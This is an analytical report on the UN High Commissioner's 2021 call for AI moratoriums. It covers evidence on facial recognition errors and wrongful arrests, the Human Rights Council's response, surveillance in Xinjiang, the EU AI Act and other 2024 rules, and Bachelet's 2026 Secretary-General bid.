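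On emotion recognition, the report again gives evidence that the method is faulty but names no victim. OHCHR cited research that found facial expressions are only weakly associated with emotions and vary across cultures and contexts. Angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl when they concentrate. Better image recognition would not solve the problem, because a system could detect every scowl and still be wrong about who is angry. This is a strong argument against using the technology in police interrogations, because an interference with rights cannot be necessary if it does not achieve its aim.

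In OHCHR's hypothetical hiring example, an algorithm learns from records favouring white, middle-aged men and then marks down equally qualified women, people of colour, and younger or older applicants. A footnote links to a Reuters story about Amazon, which had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it penalised women's CVs. The Amazon case shows that an algorithm can learn such bias, but it is weak evidence that people missed out on jobs, because Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

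### Wrongful arrests and error rates

The press release made a stronger claim about arrests than the report did. The text published on Scoop referred to "numerous cases" of people treated unjustly because of AI, and gave arrests due to flawed facial recognition as an example. The report warned of mistaken identification but described no actual wrongful arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to blurry footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. By the time Bachelet spoke, three such arrests had become public in the United States, all of Black men. Her word "numerous" is therefore fair only if it covers unjust treatment by AI in general, not just these arrests.

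*The Washington Post*'s investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) raised the count of wrongful arrests to at least eight. It found that police could have ruled out most of these suspects with basic steps such as checking their alibis, and that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The true number could be higher, since police often do not disclose that they used the software. No one can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest without knowing how many searches police ran.

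These systems are AI in the narrow sense. The software suggested the wrong person, and the police were wrong to treat that lead as proof. A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer bad leads, but officers might trust the remaining ones more.

Recent evidence on error rates supports the Office's concern about particular groups. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm that police used to search a national database of photographs. At a low match threshold, the share of searches that produced a false match was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black women it was 9.9%. These figures are for one algorithm at one setting, and the Home Office said it had bought a replacement whose tests showed no significant bias.

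Raising the threshold reduces the disparity but also produces fewer leads. *The Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised it to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after forces complained. The remaining bias therefore resulted partly from a choice about how to use the software.

Unequal error rates can have a large effect even when a minority is small. In the earlier illustration, suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the crowd and has a false-match rate of 1%, while everyone else's rate is still 0.1%. The software would wrongly flag about 1,000 people from the minority and 900 from the rest, so a tenth of the crowd would receive more than half the false alarms.

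### Is "catastrophic" too strong?

Most people use "catastrophe" for something like an earthquake or a famine, and nothing in the report is comparable. The English grades were unfair, but the government replaced them within days, and nobody showed that the unfit COVID-19 tools had caused mass deaths. Officials who exaggerate by calling serious but limited harms catastrophic also make it harder to describe something worse, and by 2026 Türk needed a stronger term.

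Human rights practice measures severity differently. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. An innocent person who loses a job and a home after an arrest has suffered a personal catastrophe, even if it never appears in national statistics. By this standard, a system that records everyone's movements in a city could do very severe harm without physically injuring anyone, because it affects so many people and a government can't easily undo years of self-censorship.

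Bachelet emphasized that AI could feed human rights violations "at an enormous scale with virtually no visibility", according to the press release on Scoop. The English grades show why visibility matters. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning, so they could compare them and protest. Job applicants whom software rejects one at a time have no such opportunity, so an equally unfair hiring system could run for years.

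But hidden harm is also hard to measure, which weakens the argument as evidence. Nobody can know that the total is catastrophic without seeing how many people a system has injured. Hidden harm does justify the demand for audits and public registers of AI systems, which would reveal the total.

Two cases that the report omits would have better supported the word "catastrophic". One is Myanmar, which Türk mentioned in his February 2026 interview. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled the country after the army's attacks in 2017, and hate speech had spread widely on social media beforehand. OHCHR explained in 2021 that recommendation systems often promote sensational content to hold users' attention, and that some had suggested violent abusers to their victims as potential friends, but it did not connect this to Myanmar. The events in Myanmar were a catastrophe, but the army carried out the violence,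 and it is difficult to establish how much the ranking software contributed.

The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is separate from SyRI. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that many repay their entire allowance. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, eight months before the report came out. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described how the authority's risk-scoring model, which learned from data, treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

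For those families "catastrophic" is no exaggeration. The software helped choose whom to investigate, but much of the financial ruin came from a rule that let officials reclaim a full year's allowance over a small mistake. This fits Bachelet's wording, in which she blamed the use of AI without regard for people's rights. Suspending the software would have spared some families an investigation but left the repayment rule in force for everyone else.

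## What became of the call after September 2021?

Three weeks after Bachelet's call, the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on privacy and AI. The Council accepted much of her Office's analysis but did not ask states to suspend anything. Legislators have since banned some of the uses she objected to, especially in the European Union, but the main bans there came from proposals made before her call.

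### The Human Rights Council's resolution

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, without a vote on 7 October 2021. Brazil and Germany led the work on it, according to the Association for Progressive Communications, a network that campaigns on internet rights. In the resolution, member states recognised that AI "can pose serious risks to the right to privacy", particularly when used for profiling, facial recognition, behavioural prediction and scoring individuals. They also noted reports that facial recognition is less accurate for women and non-white people.

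The Council called on states to:

- ensure that facial recognition and other biometric technologies do not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, including of peaceful protesters;
- do more to combat discrimination resulting from AI, including through due diligence;
- protect people from abusive surveillance by regulating the sale, transfer, use and export of the technology.

It also encouraged states and companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which was one of the 2021 report's main recommendations. A footnote cites that report, and the Council noted the Office's reports "with interest", a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing its recommendations. Though modest, this is the clearest documentary link between Bachelet's report and a later decision by governments.

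Without a moratorium, police who already run face-recognition cameras in a railway station may leave them on under resolution 48/4. The burden of proof no longer lies with the authorities. Someone who objects has to show that the surveillance is arbitrary or unlawful, which is difficult for a passenger who does not know whether the software has scanned their face.

The Council also treated the scoring of individuals as a serious risk, whereas Bachelet's Office had wanted governments to ban social scoring outright.

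Timing may explain part of the difference, since delegations had only three weeks between the report's release and the resolution's adoption. Seeking consensus probably mattered more. A resolution that passes without a vote has to be acceptable to governments that use these systems, and Council members in 2021 included China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom.

### How campaigners, governments and companies responded

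APC welcomed both the report and the resolution but said the Council now had to go further. It wanted member states to back a global moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on technologies that cannot comply with human rights law.

A few governments acted on spyware. In November 2021, the United States put NSO Group and Candiru on a trade blacklist that restricts American exports to them. In April 2022, Costa Rica became the first state to support a moratorium on the spyware trade. The American measure was narrower than Bachelet had asked for, because it punished particular companies and left their competitors free to trade.

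The European Parliament came closest to Bachelet's position on facial recognition. On 6 October 2021 it voted by 377 to 248 for a non-binding resolution that sought a moratorium on most police use of facial recognition to identify people. Although the vote came the month after her call, the responsible committee had approved the draft that summer, so it was not written in response to her.

Companies' decisions are similarly weak evidence of her influence. Amazon had already extended its suspension of facial recognition sales to police indefinitely in May 2021. In November 2021 Meta said it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the templates of more than a billion people, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw software that claimed to infer emotions from faces, partly because experts did not agree on how to define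 emotions. Bachelet's Office had made much the same scientific objection, but it relied on research that was also available to Microsoft.

The best practical case against a moratorium comes from the police. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces, contributed to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts, or roughly one per 300,000 faces. Some of those arrests would have happened anyway, but a moratorium would probably have left some wanted people at large. A moratorium also prevents police from showing how well a system performs on real streets.

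Neither argument is decisive. Laboratories can measure accuracy without scanning the public, and police can run field trials with volunteers. Eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were Black, which is too small a sample to establish a rate but a good reason to keep testing for bias. The London figures weaken any case for a moratorium that rests on error rates alone, but not the Office's other objection, that accurate cameras make it easier to track people.

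Britain has moved away from a moratorium. In December 2025, its government opened a consultation on a legal framework under which police could use facial recognition more widely.

### A broader moratorium in 2022

Resolution 48/4 also asked the Office for another report on privacy. The report is dated 4 August 2022, when Bachelet was still in post. By the time the Council discussed it in September, her term had ended and her deputy, Nada Al-Nashif, was acting High Commissioner.

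The report dealt with spyware, encryption and the surveillance of public places. It said governments should hack devices only as a last resort, to deal with a specific serious crime or a serious threat to national security. It also combined and extended the September 2021 calls for moratoriums on spyware and remote biometric recognition. The Office asked states to suspend the sale and use of hacking tools, and of biometric systems that can identify or classify people in public, until adequate safeguards were in place.

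After the Council declined to adopt a moratorium, the Office asked for a wider one. The new version was also simpler, because it applied one condition to both technologies. But "adequate safeguards" is the vaguest condition the Office used in 2021, so governments could more easily claim to have met it.

### Xinjiang

China was the hardest test of whether Bachelet would apply these principles to a powerful state. Police in Xinjiang used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to select people for investigation, the kind of reliance on predictions that the 2021 report had warned against. Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered the police's mobile app for the system in 2019, found that the app directed officers to investigate behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Officers questioned some of the people the system flagged and sent some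 to detention.

In 2018, Bachelet asked for unrestricted access to China. In September 2021, the month of her AI call, she said that she could report no progress on access and that her Office was finalising an assessment of the information it had, according to *Breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by the International Service for Human Rights.

Bachelet visited China from 23 to 28 May 2022, the first visit by a High Commissioner in 17 years. ICTJ's *U.N. Human Rights Chief Asks China to Rethink Uyghur Policies* (2022) reports that she said the visit was not an investigation and that she had raised the effects of China's broad counter-terrorism measures on Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups. In her closing statement, she also questioned the police's reliance on 15 indicators to identify people with a tendency towards violent extremism. Her concern was similar to those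 about predictive policing, though the indicators did not depend on AI.

UN News (2022) reported that Bachelet and the Chinese government agreed to hold an annual strategic meeting and set up a working group. The group's topics included development, minority rights and "digital space and human rights". That last topic could have covered surveillance, but it committed China to nothing. The wording was much milder than her language on Pegasus ten months earlier, when she had spoken of "total impunity".

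Rights groups harshly criticized Bachelet's visit to China. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Condemns UN Human Rights Commissioner Michelle Bachelet’s Complicity* (2022) accused her of helping the Chinese government to "whitewash its abuses". Human Rights in China's *UN Rights Chief Reports on Her Visit to China* (2022) said her statement betrayed her mandate. Amnesty International's *Long delayed UN report must spur accountability for crimes against humanity* said she gave the impression of having walked into "a highly predictable propaganda exercise". Bachelet replied that there had been limits on the visit. According to ISHR, she said government officials had accompanied her throughout her time in Xinjiang.

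Her Office published its assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before she was due to leave office, according to *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report*. It concluded that China's arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups may constitute crimes against humanity. It also described large-scale surveillance through facial-recognition cameras, the collection of biometric data such as iris scans, and official access to people's phones. It treated this surveillance as part of the background to the detentions and also as a human rights problem in itself, affecting privacy and freedom of movement.

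The assessment's recommendation on the surveillance industry was weaker than its findings. It called on companies to strengthen their human rights risk assessments, including on whether their products could harm privacy, free movement and non-discrimination (quoted in WorldECR, 2022). A supplier could do this and keep selling. A year earlier, Bachelet had asked every state for moratoriums, and Xinjiang was among the strongest cases for them.

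Her defenders can point out that she published the assessment despite considerable pressure. Amnesty International mentions a leaked draft letter in which Chinese authorities reportedly urged her not to release it. WorldECR reported that after its release, China said it "wantonly smears and slanders" the country. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a coalition of activists, welcomed its contents in *Unconscionably Delayed UN Report Rebukes China's False Narrative on Xinjiang* (2022) but called the delay "unconscionable". Bachelet could also argue that without the visit she would have had no direct talks with China's leaders.

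Because Bachelet delayed publishing the assessment until her last day, she left others to defend it. On 6 October 2022 the Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on it. An earlier release might not have changed the result, but it would have given her time to make the case herself.

Overall, her Office applied its 2021 analysis to China but not the remedy it proposed that year. Criticism of her visit was largely fair on this subject. She and her Office made their strongest statement about surveillance in Xinjiang in writing, three months after the visit.

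### What later rules adopted

Three international texts from 2024 address some of the same issues as the call. The EU AI Act is binding law in the European Union. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. The UN General Assembly's resolution of 21 March 2024, which the United States proposed, is not binding and does not cover military AI.

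| Part of the 2021 call | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | General Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Bans a list of uses, including social scoring | Each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights | Calls on states to refrain from or stop using such systems |
| Suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI | No suspension; sets conditions for high-risk systems | Covered only by the same duty to assess | Calls on states to refrain from or stop using systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights |
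| Suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Bans live use by police, with exceptions | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The EU's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and some go beyond the examples in Bachelet's report. The Act prohibits companies from building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and it bans social scoring by private companies as well as governments. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may still use emotion recognition, although the Office had warned particularly about its use by public authorities.

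The ban on live biometric identification has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must have passed a law permitting such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

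The Act would therefore allow a short search for a kidnapped child but not permanent scanning of everyone in a station. This is arguably a better rule than Bachelet's moratorium, because it depends on the purpose of a search and does not expire when the software becomes accurate. But the exceptions for terrorism and listed crimes give police a good deal of discretion, and even a country that uses the cameras only in rare emergencies must first install them. The Act also exempts national security and lets police search recorded footage for a particular suspect under looser conditions.

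For other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU requires developers to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight before they sell a new system. In most cases, developers certify their own compliance. Systems already on the market can largely stay in use unless their developers change them significantly, although public authorities have until 2030 to bring theirs into line. The moratorium Bachelet called for would have stopped existing systems first. The EU rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and recruitment.

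The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act's central prohibitions in April 2021, five months before Bachelet's call. They would have banned social scoring by public authorities and most live biometric identification by police. Her report cited European institutions on these points, so the documents show European ideas influencing her Office but do not show her influencing the Act. She may have helped legislators who wanted stricter rules, but that is a guess.

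Of the three texts, only the Council of Europe's convention uses the word "moratorium" in this way. It obliges each government to consider one, but a government that finds nothing incompatible with human rights need not act. The convention also lets states decide how far to apply its detailed duties to private companies, and it exempts national security. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind them to carry it out.

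The General Assembly's resolution comes closest to the wording of Bachelet's call. Her Office asked states to ban AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". The Assembly called on them to refrain from using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The Assembly probably took this wording from the 2021 report or from another UN text that repeated it, but the similarity does not prove which. The Assembly asked states only to stop using such systems, not to stop companies from selling them.

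### Bachelet's 2026 candidacy

In 2026 Bachelet ran for UN Secretary-General. Her manifesto, *Vision Statement* (Bachelet, 2026), presented AI mainly as an opportunity for education, health and climate resilience, with the UN as a forum to ensure that innovation respects human rights. At a candidates' debate in July, she again called for a "smart mix" of measures, with clear rules for governments and companies alongside room to innovate, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*. She did not mention a moratorium in that answer.

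In a letter to The Clinic, *Michelle Bachelet, la mejor candidata para prevenir los peligros de la IA* (2026), the American television host Alexander Heffner, a supporter, presented Bachelet as the leader who could protect humanity from superintelligent machines. The remarks he quoted from her were more modest. She wanted developers to ask how a product might affect human rights before they built it, a point she had made at Stanford in 2019. In April she had told the General Assembly that climate change was the biggest threat to humanity, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue for the position of the next Secretary-General*.

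Chile withdrew its support in March after a change of government, but Mexico and Brazil continued to back her. She left the race on 19 September, a day after an informal Security Council poll in which one member reportedly encouraged her candidacy and eleven discouraged it, according to MercoPress' *Bachelet withdraws her UN bid after the third Security Council straw poll* (2026). On 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a candidate, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).
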